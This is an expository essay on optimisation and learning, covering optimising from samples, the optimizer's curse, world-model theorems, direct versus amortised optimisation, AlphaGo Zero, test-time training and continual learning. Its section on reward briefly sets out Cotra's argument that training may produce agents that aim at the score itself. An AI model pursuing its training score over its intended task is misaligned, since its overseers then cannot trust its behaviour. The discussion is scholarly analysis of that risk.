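The number of people reached is a *coverage function*, which scores a set of options by the total weight of everything that at least one of them covers. These functions are easy to optimise for anyone who can look up the score of any set. A *greedy* search, which keeps adding whichever option helps most, is guaranteed to get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Coverage functions are also easy to learn, since a manageable number of samples is enough to fit a model that is nearly right about most new sets from the same source.

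Balkanski and colleagues call a class of functions *optimisable from samples* if some method can use sets and their scores to find a set worth at least a fixed share of the best one, with high probability. The number of samples may grow only as a fixed power of the number of options, n. (Without the comparison to the best set, the task would be trivial, since the charity could simply repeat its best past campaign.) They proved that no method can guarantee more than a share of

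2^(−Ω(√log n))

for coverage functions, where Ω stands for "at least some constant times". This share falls towards zero as n grows, although slowly. The limit applies even to a method with unlimited computing time, because the samples don't contain enough information.

Different records would have solved the charity's problem, since a few campaigns with two newsletters from the same publisher would have been enough. The theorem, however, holds for every way of drawing the samples. The proof assigns the options to groups at random, so a small set almost always contains only a few members of each group, and the good and bad groups look alike. A large set almost always contains so many "masking" options, like the letters, that they cover everything. The learner may be able to work out what the groups are, but not which one is good.

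Models learned from samples are accurate on average over cases like the samples, but the best set may be unlike any of them. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation for similar failures that Balkanski and Singer found in later work. One failure concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped, so anyone who can measure the slope can follow it down to the minimum. Balkanski and Singer constructed a class of convex functions, with values between 0 and 1, that is learnable from samples. Yet no method using a manageable number of samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum.

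Some objectives are easier. If every option adds a fixed amount to the score, an agent can estimate these amounts from the samples and choose the options that add the most. Balkanski and colleagues also cover cases where options overlap to a limited extent. If the other options can reduce what an option adds by at most a fraction c, the agent can get close to (1 − c)² of the best score, or 64% when c is 0.2.

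### Accuracy where the search goes

Qian and colleagues argue that, for learning to be enough, the model has to be accurate along the path the search takes but can be wrong elsewhere. They prove that this accuracy is sufficient for several combinations of objective and search method, including greedy search on objectives like the charity's and gradient descent on convex functions.

Suppose the charity searches greedily and has placed one advert with each publisher. Its model now has to predict how many new people an eleventh advert would reach, which is 500 with the exceptional publisher and none with the others. If the prediction is right, the greedy search will place the other 90 adverts correctly and reach 50,000 people.

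This describes what an optimiser needs to know better than average accuracy does. But it doesn't show how the charity could acquire that knowledge, because its records contain no such campaigns. Qian and colleagues suggest arranging past records into sequences of improving options and training a model to produce more sequences like them. In their own tests on five standard design tasks, this method had an average rank of 3.1 among 25 methods. The result is encouraging, but the theorems don't guarantee that such sequences follow the right path.

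### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An optimiser can also overestimate the option it picks, even when its estimates are right on average. Suppose a gardener tests ten varieties of tomato that, unknown to her, all have the same true yield. Each test has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 kg. The highest of the ten estimates exceeds the true yield by an average of 1.54 kg. The average excess is 0.56 kg with two varieties and, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes, about 2 kg with 30. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

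The varieties don't have to be equal for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let i be the variety that the gardener picks and j the one that is truly best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, or she would have picked j. The true yield of i is at most that of j. Therefore

estimate(i) − truth(i) ≥ estimate(j) − truth(j)

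The right-hand side averages zero, because j doesn't depend on the test results and its estimate is unbiased. So her disappointment, the left-hand side, averages zero or more.

The curse is weaker when the true values are far apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate even without a lucky error. With two varieties, the average excess falls from 0.56 kg to 0.21 kg if one truly yields 2 kg more than the other. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the numbers they had published for this effect, but the pattern remains. The curse is also weaker when the errors are shared. If a wet summer raises all ten estimates by the same amount, it doesn't change which variety has the highest estimate.

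### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates as noisy evidence and combine them with a prior. Suppose the gardener knows the average of the varieties' true yields and their variance, V. She should multiply each estimate's deviation from that average by V/(V + error variance). If V is 1, an estimate of 2 kg above average with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1 kg above average. If she picks the variety with the highest shrunken estimate, she won't be disappointed on average, provided that her prior is right.

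Shrinking can also change her choice. Suppose variety A tests at 2 kg with an error variance of 1, and variety B tests at 2.5 kg on a smaller plot with an error variance of 4. If V is 1, A shrinks to 1 kg and B to 0.5 kg, so she should choose A. If V is 16, A shrinks to 1.88 kg and B to 2 kg, so she should choose B.

Her choice therefore depends on V, and Ben-Haim objects that it isn't clear where she would get such a number. Statisticians often estimate it from the options themselves. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of hierarchical analysis, as did a similar paper published a year later. If the ten estimates vary no more than test errors alone would make them vary, V is probably close to zero and she should shrink them almost completely. But with only ten estimates, their variance could easily be 1.5 instead of 1 even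 if all the varieties are equal. She would then put V at 0.5 and shrink the estimates by only two-thirds.

Ben-Haim prefers a method that needs no prior. The gardener decides on the lowest yield she would accept, then picks the variety whose estimate could be too high by the most standard deviations without the true yield falling below that minimum. If she needs 1 kg above the average, A's estimate can be too high by 1 standard deviation and B's by only 0.75, so she picks A. If she needs more than 1.5 kg above the average, she picks B. She has to say how much she needs rather than justify a prior, which is often easier, but she doesn't learn from this method what yield to expect.

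*Double estimation* uses one set of tests to pick a variety and an independent second test to estimate its yield. The errors that affected the choice don't affect the second test, so its estimate is unbiased. Programmers apply the same idea to Q-learning, where the highest entry in a row of the table tends to be too high. They keep two tables and use one to choose the next action and the other to value it. But splitting the data makes each estimate noisier, so the learner picks worse options more often. The second estimate is right on average about the chosen option, but that option is sometimes not the best one, so the estimate tends to be too low for the best option.

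### Must a good regulator be a model?

A learner can have a good model and still optimise badly, and an agent can also optimise well without a good model. Suppose a quiz team's score is the score of its best member. Balkanski and colleagues show that one can optimise objectives of this kind from samples even when one cannot recover the whole function. The team's manager can find the best player from old results, but she cannot tell how good a player is if that player has always played beside a better teammate.

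Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity steady, as a thermostat does. They proved something much weaker than this famous *good regulator theorem*. As *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains, they showed, under strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. They then counted the policy itself as the model.

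By this standard, a blackout blind that is always down counts as a model of the weather, because it keeps the room equally dark in sun and cloud, and its policy is deterministic, since it never changes position. The LessWrong discussion *Has anybody used quantification over utility functions to…* sets out another version of the theorem, in which *some* optimal policy first builds a model of the environment and then uses that model to act. There may be much simpler optimal policies that don't build a model.

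### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the probabilities of what follows each action don't change. They also assume that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The result applies to agents whose chance of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. It assumes nothing about how the agent works inside.

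An observer can recover the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a heavy door that opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer who has never seen the door wants to find out this number. She lets the robot choose between two goals. It can press a green button and then have the door open on at most 6 of the next 10 pushes, or press a red button and then have it open on more than 6. The first outcome has a probability of 0.35 and the second 0.65, so a capable robot presses red. If she changes the 6 to a 7, the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38, and the robot presses green. From these button presses alone, she can infer that the door typically opens on 7 pushes out of 10.

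If P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after a given action, the theorem guarantees an estimate with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, this gives the following limits:

| Depth of goals, n | Error if the agent does at least 90% as well as possible | Error if it does at least 10% as well |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
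| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events, so an agent can be competent without knowing much about them. If the door opened on only one push in 1,000, the limit on the error at a depth of 101 and 90% success would be 0.005, about five times the probability itself.

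Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, their agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. They still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to pursue longer goals. This suggests the method can tolerate some failures, at least in small environments.

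The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their first action. If such an agent wants the door open at the next step, it should push, whether pushing works 30% or 70% of the time, as long as no other action works better. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for these immediate goals puts no useful limits on what the probabilities could be. An optimiser therefore needs knowledge of these probabilities only when its goals have several steps.

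### Agents that act at random or cannot see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided they do more than half as well as possible. This condition is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to decide which button to press would always do at least half as well as the best robot, but its choices would carry no information about the door.

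Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that work. Suppose the observer asks a perfect robot to choose between the door opening r times in a row and the door staying shut s times in a row. The robot will prefer three openings (0.7³ = 0.34) to the door staying shut once (0.30), but will prefer the door staying shut once to four openings (0.24). These two choices show that the probability of the door opening is between 0.68 and 0.72. The error also falls faster with these goals as the depth increases.

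The extension to agents that can't see the whole state is less impressive than it sounds. It covers even an agent to which every state looks the same, because the observer still defines the goals in terms of the hidden states. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that after its first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it has unlimited time. The agent might not need to know the hidden probabilities if the goals were about what it can observe, and the theorem might be false if speed mattered.

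### How much information control requires

An older theorem concerns what a controller must know about the present state, instead of how the state will change. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compare controllers that act blindly with controllers that first observe the system. They measure success by how far the controller reduces the system's *entropy*, which is its unpredictability in bits. The theorem, which first appeared in their earlier paper *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, is

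entropy removed ≤ (most that any blind controller could remove) + I

where I is the *mutual information* between the controller's action and the starting state. This is the number of bits that one could learn about the state by seeing the action.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains the theorem with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player, who may see some of the digits, types a string. If the two strings match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs its own string. To make the output as predictable as possible, the player should copy the digits she can see and type 1 for each of the others.

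| Digits the player can see | Entropy of the output, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 |

A blind player could remove at most 1 bit, and only if the computer chose between 00000 and one other string that she knew in advance. A player whose output is always 00000 has removed 5 bits. Without knowing how she played, we can therefore infer that she had at least 4 bits of information about the computer's string.

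Information doesn't guarantee success, since a player who sees all five digits and types the opposite of each one has 5 bits of information and never matches the string. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes mutual information as probably necessary, but not sufficient, for a model of the world. Its example is noise-cancelling headphones, which detect incoming sound and produce the opposite wave, whereas earplugs reduce noise without detecting it. The headphones have much information about the sound, but they need not have learned anything, because an engineer designed their response.

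### Whose model is it, and who learned it?

The headphones example is also an objection to Richens and colleagues' claim that a general agent "must have learned" a model of its environment. Their proof uses only the agent's policy, which doesn't show how the agent produces its choices or where they came from.

The agent may never use the model. Suppose an engineer works out the best first button for every goal the observer might set and stores the answers in a table. The observer could still recover the 70% from the robot's choices, although the robot only looks up answers and never predicts what the door will do. Richens and colleagues accept this, saying the theorem shows that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. The robot may not have a model in the sense that the driver has a model of the roads, because it can't use its table to predict anything.

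Their result is still more informative than older theorems that fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices. Even a random policy fits some combination of beliefs and preferences, so finding one is no evidence of what the agent knows. The method with the buttons recovers probabilities that match the real door, which would be very unlikely if the agent had no information about it. For example, filling in a table of 20 either-or answers by coin toss would get them all right about once in a million tries.

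The agent also need not have learned the model. The engineer may have measured the door and written the table before switching the robot on. Similarly, evolution could have supplied the knowledge of an animal that is born knowing how to act. One objection is that the information must have come from experience at some point. This is true of the engineer, who had to observe the door, but it means that the engineer learned, not the optimiser. The objection is harder to apply to evolution, because the reference entry *Optimization* treats natural selection as an optimiser that searches among genetic possibilities. If that is right, optimisation supplied the animal's knowledge, and whether the species also learned depends on how broadly we define learning.

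Like the driver with a complete map, such an agent can optimise without learning. Learning becomes necessary when nobody can supply the right model in advance. Richens and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a model of what causes what. For example, suppose the robot may meet either a door that opens on 70% of pushes or an identical-looking one that opens on 30%. For many of the observer's goals, the right button differs between the two doors, so no fixed table can be right for both. If the robot chooses well after practising with whichever door it meets, the practice must have changed how it chooses.

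## Searching for an answer and having learned one

The robot with a table of first buttons doesn't need to search for the right button, because an engineer did so in advance. An agent can also spare itself repeated searches by learning the answer. The driver can add up the lengths of four routes every time she sets out, or she can learn which road to take and stop calculating.

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge names these two approaches. *Direct optimisation* computes a good answer afresh for each case, by search or planning. *Amortised optimisation* learns a function from cases to good answers, then applies it to new cases without another search.

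"Amortised" is an accounting term for spreading a large cost over many uses. Suppose a search takes 10 seconds per question, while a network takes 10,000 seconds to train and then answers each question in 0.1 seconds. After about 1,010 questions, the network has taken less total time than the search would have, including training.

### Two kinds of optimiser, or two ends of a scale

Millidge argues that the two kinds of optimiser would differ even with unlimited computing power. A direct optimiser would find the best answer, while an amortised one could at best reproduce the pattern in its data, so a network trained on amateurs' chess games would still play like an amateur. He infers that amortised agents are likely to behave much as they have before, while a direct optimiser may suddenly do something new. If so, amortised agents are probably safer.

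Some commenters on the post doubt that the distinction is so sharp. One describes a spectrum based on how much searching the trained model does itself, since a network trained to answer in one go may have learned to search internally. Millidge accepts that this could happen, but thinks networks with a fixed number of steps can do little of it. Another commenter points out that a reinforcement learner can use extra computing power to gather more experience, so its data need not limit it the way amateurs' games limit the chess network.

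A third gives an example in which both methods serve the same objective. Developers can train a language model to produce replies that score well, or they can leave the model unchanged, generate many replies and discard the bad ones. In the earlier example of rude and polite replies, both methods gave the same mixture, but with discarding, developers have to generate an average of 1.46 replies for each one they keep. The methods differ only in when the computing happens.

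The objection seems right about whole systems, because many combine the two methods in different proportions. Millidge himself expects advanced AI to combine them, as he thinks people do. People rely on habit in familiar situations and plan when a task is new and important.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton claimed that two general methods, search and learning, seem to keep improving as computing power grows. Researchers who built human knowledge into their programs made quick progress, but in his view the general methods overtook them. Sutton's distinction is close to Millidge's, although learning for Sutton includes more than learning good answers.

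AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017, used each method to improve the other. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in its training games, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. At every position in a simulation, it picks the move with the highest value of

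(average result so far) + c × (network's probability for the move) × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

where c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes and the search has seldom tried. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average result of 0.50, so it scores 0.57. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 19 visits and an average of 0.55, so it scores 0.65 and the search tries it next.

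Suppose that by the end, 70% of the simulations have gone through B. The search now favours a move to which the network gave a probability of only 20%. Training then moves the network's probability for B towards 70%, to imitate the search, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better moves for the network to imitate.

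The program started with the rules and no human games. Silver and colleagues measured its strength in Elo points, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals in 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
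| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search, so it had learned much of what searching would find. But search still added 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program, though the formula may be unreliable for such a large gap.

AlphaGo Zero also supports the commenter's claim that data need not limit an amortised optimiser. Its network only imitated its training data, but that data came from a player that was always somewhat better than the network.

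### Training a model on the one problem it has to solve

AlphaGo Zero trained before its matches and did not change during them. In *test-time training*, the learner trains after it has seen the case it must handle. Statisticians have sometimes used this idea since the 1970s, fitting a separate model for each new case using only the most similar past cases. The fruit seller could find the ten melons most like the new one and fit a line to them.

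*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies test-time training to open problems in mathematics, programming and biology. A run of its method, TTT-Discover, makes 25,600 attempts at a single problem, in 50 rounds of 512, and costs about $500. In each attempt, a language model writes a program, usually to improve on an earlier solution, and an automatic test scores the result. After each round, reinforcement learning adjusts the model.

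The method uses a rule like AlphaGo Zero's to choose which earlier solutions to improve. The main difference is that it scores a solution by the best result that solution has led to, rather than the average.

The objective changes for the same reason. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, because the agent will use its policy again and again. Here only the best solution matters, and the policy is a means of finding it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore maximise

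J = log E[e^(λ × reward)]

where a larger λ gives more weight to the best attempts. When λ is close to zero, J/λ is close to the expected reward. As λ grows, J/λ approaches the highest reward the policy can get.

Suppose a safe policy always gets a reward of 1, while a bold one gets 3 in 5% of attempts and otherwise 0.

| Policy | Expected reward | J/λ when λ = 2 | Chance that the best of 64 attempts gets 3 |
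|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Bold | 0.15 | 1.53 | 96% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would rank the safe policy higher. J ranks the bold policy higher, which is the better choice for someone who can make 64 attempts and keep the best. The method adjusts λ for each starting solution because no constant value worked well on every task.

### Results with and without training

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared their method with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training. Some of their results are:

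| Problem | Best human result | Untrained model, best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Program for a graphics chip, in microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Geometry programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
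| Removing noise from cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The first two problems ask for a mathematical function that proves a tighter limit on some quantity. TTT-Discover set new records on both, but on a second autocorrelation inequality it fell just short of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches without training its models further. It also did not beat the best human entry in another contest for graphics chips.

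Comparing a trained model with independent attempts gives training too much credit, because TTT-Discover also builds on earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the two effects on the graphics chip problem. These are the running times, in microseconds, of the best program from each run:

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
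| Training on expected reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Training on J | 5,274 | 1,203 |

In experiments by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, training achieved almost nothing when every attempt started from scratch. Building on earlier solutions helped a great deal even without training, and combining the two worked best. These results, like AlphaGo Zero's ratings, suggest that search and learning make each other more useful, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that learning has often superseded search on hard problems such as Go.

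### Learning without wanting to generalise

TTT-Discover's model only has to solve one problem, and it doesn't matter if it becomes worse at everything else. This can still count as learning, because a learner normally has to do well on new cases, and each attempt at the problem is a new case. The model improves only if what it gained from earlier programs applies to programs it has not yet written. If it had only memorised its best attempt, it would repeat that attempt and never beat it.

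So the model needs to generalise from one attempt to the next but not from one problem to another, though it may do both. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention an experiment in which reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem made a model better at other problems from the same collection. They also point out that people seldom separate practice from performance. Someone driving to work wants to get there, and also gains driving experience.

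The model's learning is also part of an optimisation process, because it makes the search for a solution more effective. In some systems, the model learns how to search. *PACEvolve++* (2026) trains a small model to give strategic advice while a larger model, which it does not train, writes the programs. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly. A small model chooses which past experiment to build on and what to try next, and a second model writes the code.

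Juneja and colleagues report that test-time training raised the small model's average score on 12 tasks from 0.72 to 1.01, where 0 is a simple baseline and 1 is the best human result. One task, predicting who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, inflates both averages. The trained model's accuracy on it was 0.998, against a human best of 0.83, which gives a score of about 3.6. Without that task, training raised the average from about 0.52 to about 0.77, a considerable improvement but still below the best human results.

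### Keeping notes instead of changing the model

A model can also benefit from experience without its parameters changing. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the search methods of TTT-Discover and a similar system but replaced training with written notes. At regular intervals, the model records practical lessons from the programs it has tested and the ideas behind the programs that raised the score. It consults these notes when it writes new programs.

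The notes gave better results than training in all nine comparisons. On Erdős's problem, the model that TTT-Discover had used reached 0.380862 with notes, 0.380876 with training and 0.380945 with neither. With a smaller model, keeping notes took 83–85% less computation than training. Combining notes with training gave worse results than notes alone on both problems where Liu and colleagues tried it.

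These margins are small, and Liu and colleagues took the scores for training from the original papers instead of rerunning the training. With the smaller model on Erdős's problem, notes beat training by only 0.000005. In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran TTT-Discover three times with a model of the same size, and its average was 0.000063 worse than the published score. Variation between runs could easily explain the advantage of notes on that problem. The saving in computation is much larger and so more convincing.

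Feng and colleagues also compared TTT-Discover with four search methods that use untrained models. With the smaller of two models, TTT-Discover narrowly beat all four on six mathematical problems but did worse than the best of them at removing noise from cell data. With the larger model, it led on five of the six problems and on the cell data. Feng and colleagues report averages over three runs but not how much the runs varied, so it is hard to tell how many of these leads are real.

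Liu and colleagues present their result as an alternative to training, but it still involves learning, because the notes are a lasting change that comes from experience and improves later attempts. The model stays the same, but the system made up of the model and its notes learns, just as the fruit seller learns by adding to her notebook.

### New abilities or better odds

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on large collections of problems whose answers a program can check, and the trained models solve many more problems on the first attempt. Yang Yue and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), asked whether the models had gained new abilities or had only become more likely to give answers they could already produce.

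They used a measure called *pass@k*. A model answers each problem k times, and it passes if at least one answer is right. (To reduce the effect of luck, testers usually collect a larger number of answers, n, and calculate the chance that k of them chosen at random would include a right one. If c of the n are right, this is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C counts the ways of choosing k answers.)

Suppose an untrained model gets one problem right 20% of the time and a harder one 1% of the time. After training, it gets the first right 90% of the time and the second never. The average over the two problems is:

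| Attempts per problem, k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 45% | 50% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k was large. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning remained "bounded" by that of the original models. They suggest that current methods may explore the enormous space of possible texts too poorly to find anything new.

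In Millidge's terms, this would mean that reinforcement learning amortises a search that repeated sampling could have done. Even so, most users benefit a lot when each answer is more likely to be right, because someone who can't check the answers can't pick the right one out of 256.

One objection to the measure is that a model can pass by luck. Answers in one popular mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed counting an answer only if the reasoning is also right, and reported that trained models then kept their lead at large k. Luck is a less likely explanation in programming, where the answer has to pass a set of tests. Another objection is that the training was too short. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, reports that a model trained for much longer solved some kinds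 of problem that the original never solved, however often the researchers sampled it.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if it follows a curriculum, a planned order of tasks. For example, suppose a problem has three steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in a million attempts, so 25,600 attempts would probably bring no reward to learn from. If the trainers supply the first two steps, the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts and can start to improve. They can then supply only the first step, and finally none. If the model ends up getting each step right half the time, it will solve the whole problem 12.5% of the time.

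The original model could in principle also have solved this problem, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability. If unlimited attempts were allowed, nothing that reinforcement learning produced would count as a new ability. The dispute therefore only makes sense for a feasible number of attempts, and a rise in the chance of success from one in a million to one in eight is then effectively a new ability.

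The experiment on the graphics chip fits Yue and colleagues' diagnosis, because training helped much more once attempts could build on earlier solutions. The experiment covers only one problem, but it suggests that what reinforcement learning can add depends on how well the learner explores.

### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

In AlphaGo Zero and TTT-Discover, the same agent searches and learns, whereas in evolution the search happens outside the individual animal or plant. Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) proposes that evolution is a restricted kind of learning.

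In Valiant's model, a genome encodes a rule for how an organism responds to its conditions, and an ideal rule always gives the best response. A genome's performance is the share of cases in which its rule agrees with the ideal rule minus the share in which it disagrees. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants. Selection picks one that performs noticeably better or, if there are none, one that performs about as well. A class of rules is *evolvable* if this process reaches nearly perfect performance from any starting point, in a number of generations that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

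Suppose a plant should flower only when it is warm, wet and light, and each condition holds half the time, independently of the others. A genome that makes it flower whenever it is warm has a performance of 0.25. Also requiring wetness raises this to 0.75, and requiring light as well raises it to 1. Each mutation improves performance, so selection can find the rule step by step.

Now suppose there are 20 conditions, and the plant should flower when an odd number of some particular group of them hold. A genome that uses any wrong group agrees with the ideal rule exactly half the time, even if the group is wrong by a single condition. Its performance is therefore zero, and selection cannot favour wrong groups that are closer to the right one. There are about a million possible groups to try. An ordinary learner who sees cases with their right answers can treat each case as an equation, and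 20 suitable cases are enough to work out the group.

Evolution is more limited than learning because it gets only an overall score, whereas a learner can examine each case. Valiant proved that everything evolvable in his sense is also learnable, but that rules that depend on whether a count is odd are learnable and not evolvable. His basic model leaves out sexual reproduction and assumes that the ideal rule never changes, so it is better evidence about the limits of simple selection than about the history of real species.

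On this account, selection is also how a species learns, because differences in how well earlier organisms survived and reproduced make lasting changes to the genome that improve later organisms' behaviour. An individual plant may neither search nor learn, and it need not represent the performance that selection has been improving.

### What reward does to a policy

Something similar may be true of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't assume such agents want reward. In policy gradient methods, reward only sets how far each update changes the policy. The update strengthens whatever in the agent led to the rewarded action, which could have been concerned with almost anything that tends to accompany reward.

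Suppose the busker has learned from his earnings to go, by habit, wherever there is a crowd. A patron now offers him ten times his usual earnings to play in an empty square. If he acts only on habit, he will walk past the square to the nearest crowd, and because he never plays in the square, he will never get the reward that could change his habit. If he plans by working out which place will pay most, he will go to the square as soon as he hears of the offer.

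Turner's argument applies to the busker with the habit. Millidge agrees that it holds for amortised agents, which repeat and extend behaviour that brought reward in the past. For direct optimisers, he writes, reward "is very much the optimization target". Whether the argument applies to an agent therefore depends on whether the agent chooses its actions by predicting their reward. In systems like AlphaGo Zero, a learned network and a search both contribute to the choice.

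Another reply draws on Ajeya Cotra's 2022 argument that training would tend to produce agents that aim at the score itself, because an agent that understood how its trainers were scoring it could get the most reward that way. On Turner's view, training can strengthen this aim only if the agent already acts on it some of the time. His argument therefore shows that an agent trained on reward won't necessarily pursue it, but leaves open the possibility that it will.

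An agent's record in training may not show whether it searches for an answer or has learned one. Some commenters on Millidge's post think that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they probably do something like a search internally. Another replies that a large enough stock of learned habits could look the same from outside. The busker's two possible policies also look the same as long as crowds pay best. One could tell them apart by announcing a change in what pays and seeing whether he changes his behaviour before he has earned anything under the new arrangement.

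## Learning that has no final solution

The busker who plans can go to the empty square as soon as he hears that it pays best. If the best place keeps changing, he will have to keep adjusting for as long as he plays. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers have neglected learning of this kind. Researchers tend to assume that an agent learning backgammon or Go will eventually play as well as possible and can then stop. The argument has three steps:

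1. An optimisation problem has a solution, and an agent that has found it can stop.
2. In some environments, an agent that stops learning does worse than one that carries on.
3. Learning in those environments is therefore better understood as adaptation than as the search for a solution.

Abel and colleagues call this a shift of emphasis and don't deny that agents pursue reward. They quote Sutton and Barto's textbook on the point that an agent can try to maximise a quantity without ever reaching the maximum. The question also matters in practice. *Position* (2026) argues for letting agents learn after developers release them, and objects to finding the best policy and then using it indefinitely.

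### Tracking a drifting buoy

A simple example supports the second step. A coastguard wants to know how far east of the harbour a buoy is. Every hour she gets a reading whose random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 km. If the buoy is anchored, her best estimate is the average of all the readings. She can update this average by moving it 1/n of the way towards the nth reading, so her steps get smaller.

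Now suppose that the buoy is adrift, and moves east or west each hour by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 km. The expected squared error of the average after n readings is

(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n) + 4/n

The second part comes from the errors in the readings and shrinks as they accumulate. The first part comes from the drift and grows without limit, because the average gives old positions as much weight as recent ones. The coastguard could instead use a constant step size, always moving her estimate 40% of the way towards the latest reading. The expected squared errors are:

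| Readings | Anchored, average | Anchored, constant step | Adrift, average | Adrift, constant step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 3.25 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 32.9 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 332.8 | 1.56 |

After 1,000 readings of the drifting buoy, the average is typically wrong by about 18 km and the constant-step estimate by 1.25 km. The constant-step estimate never settles, because even when it is exactly right, the next reading will probably move it away from the true position. This adds needless error if the buoy is anchored, but it lets the coastguard keep track of a drifting one.

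Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern with Q-learning. Their agent moved around a grid that had ten versions, with different walls and rewards, and at each step the grid had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to another version. Over 250 runs, an agent with a constant step size earned more reward on average than one whose step size shrank to zero.

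### When the best agents never stop learning

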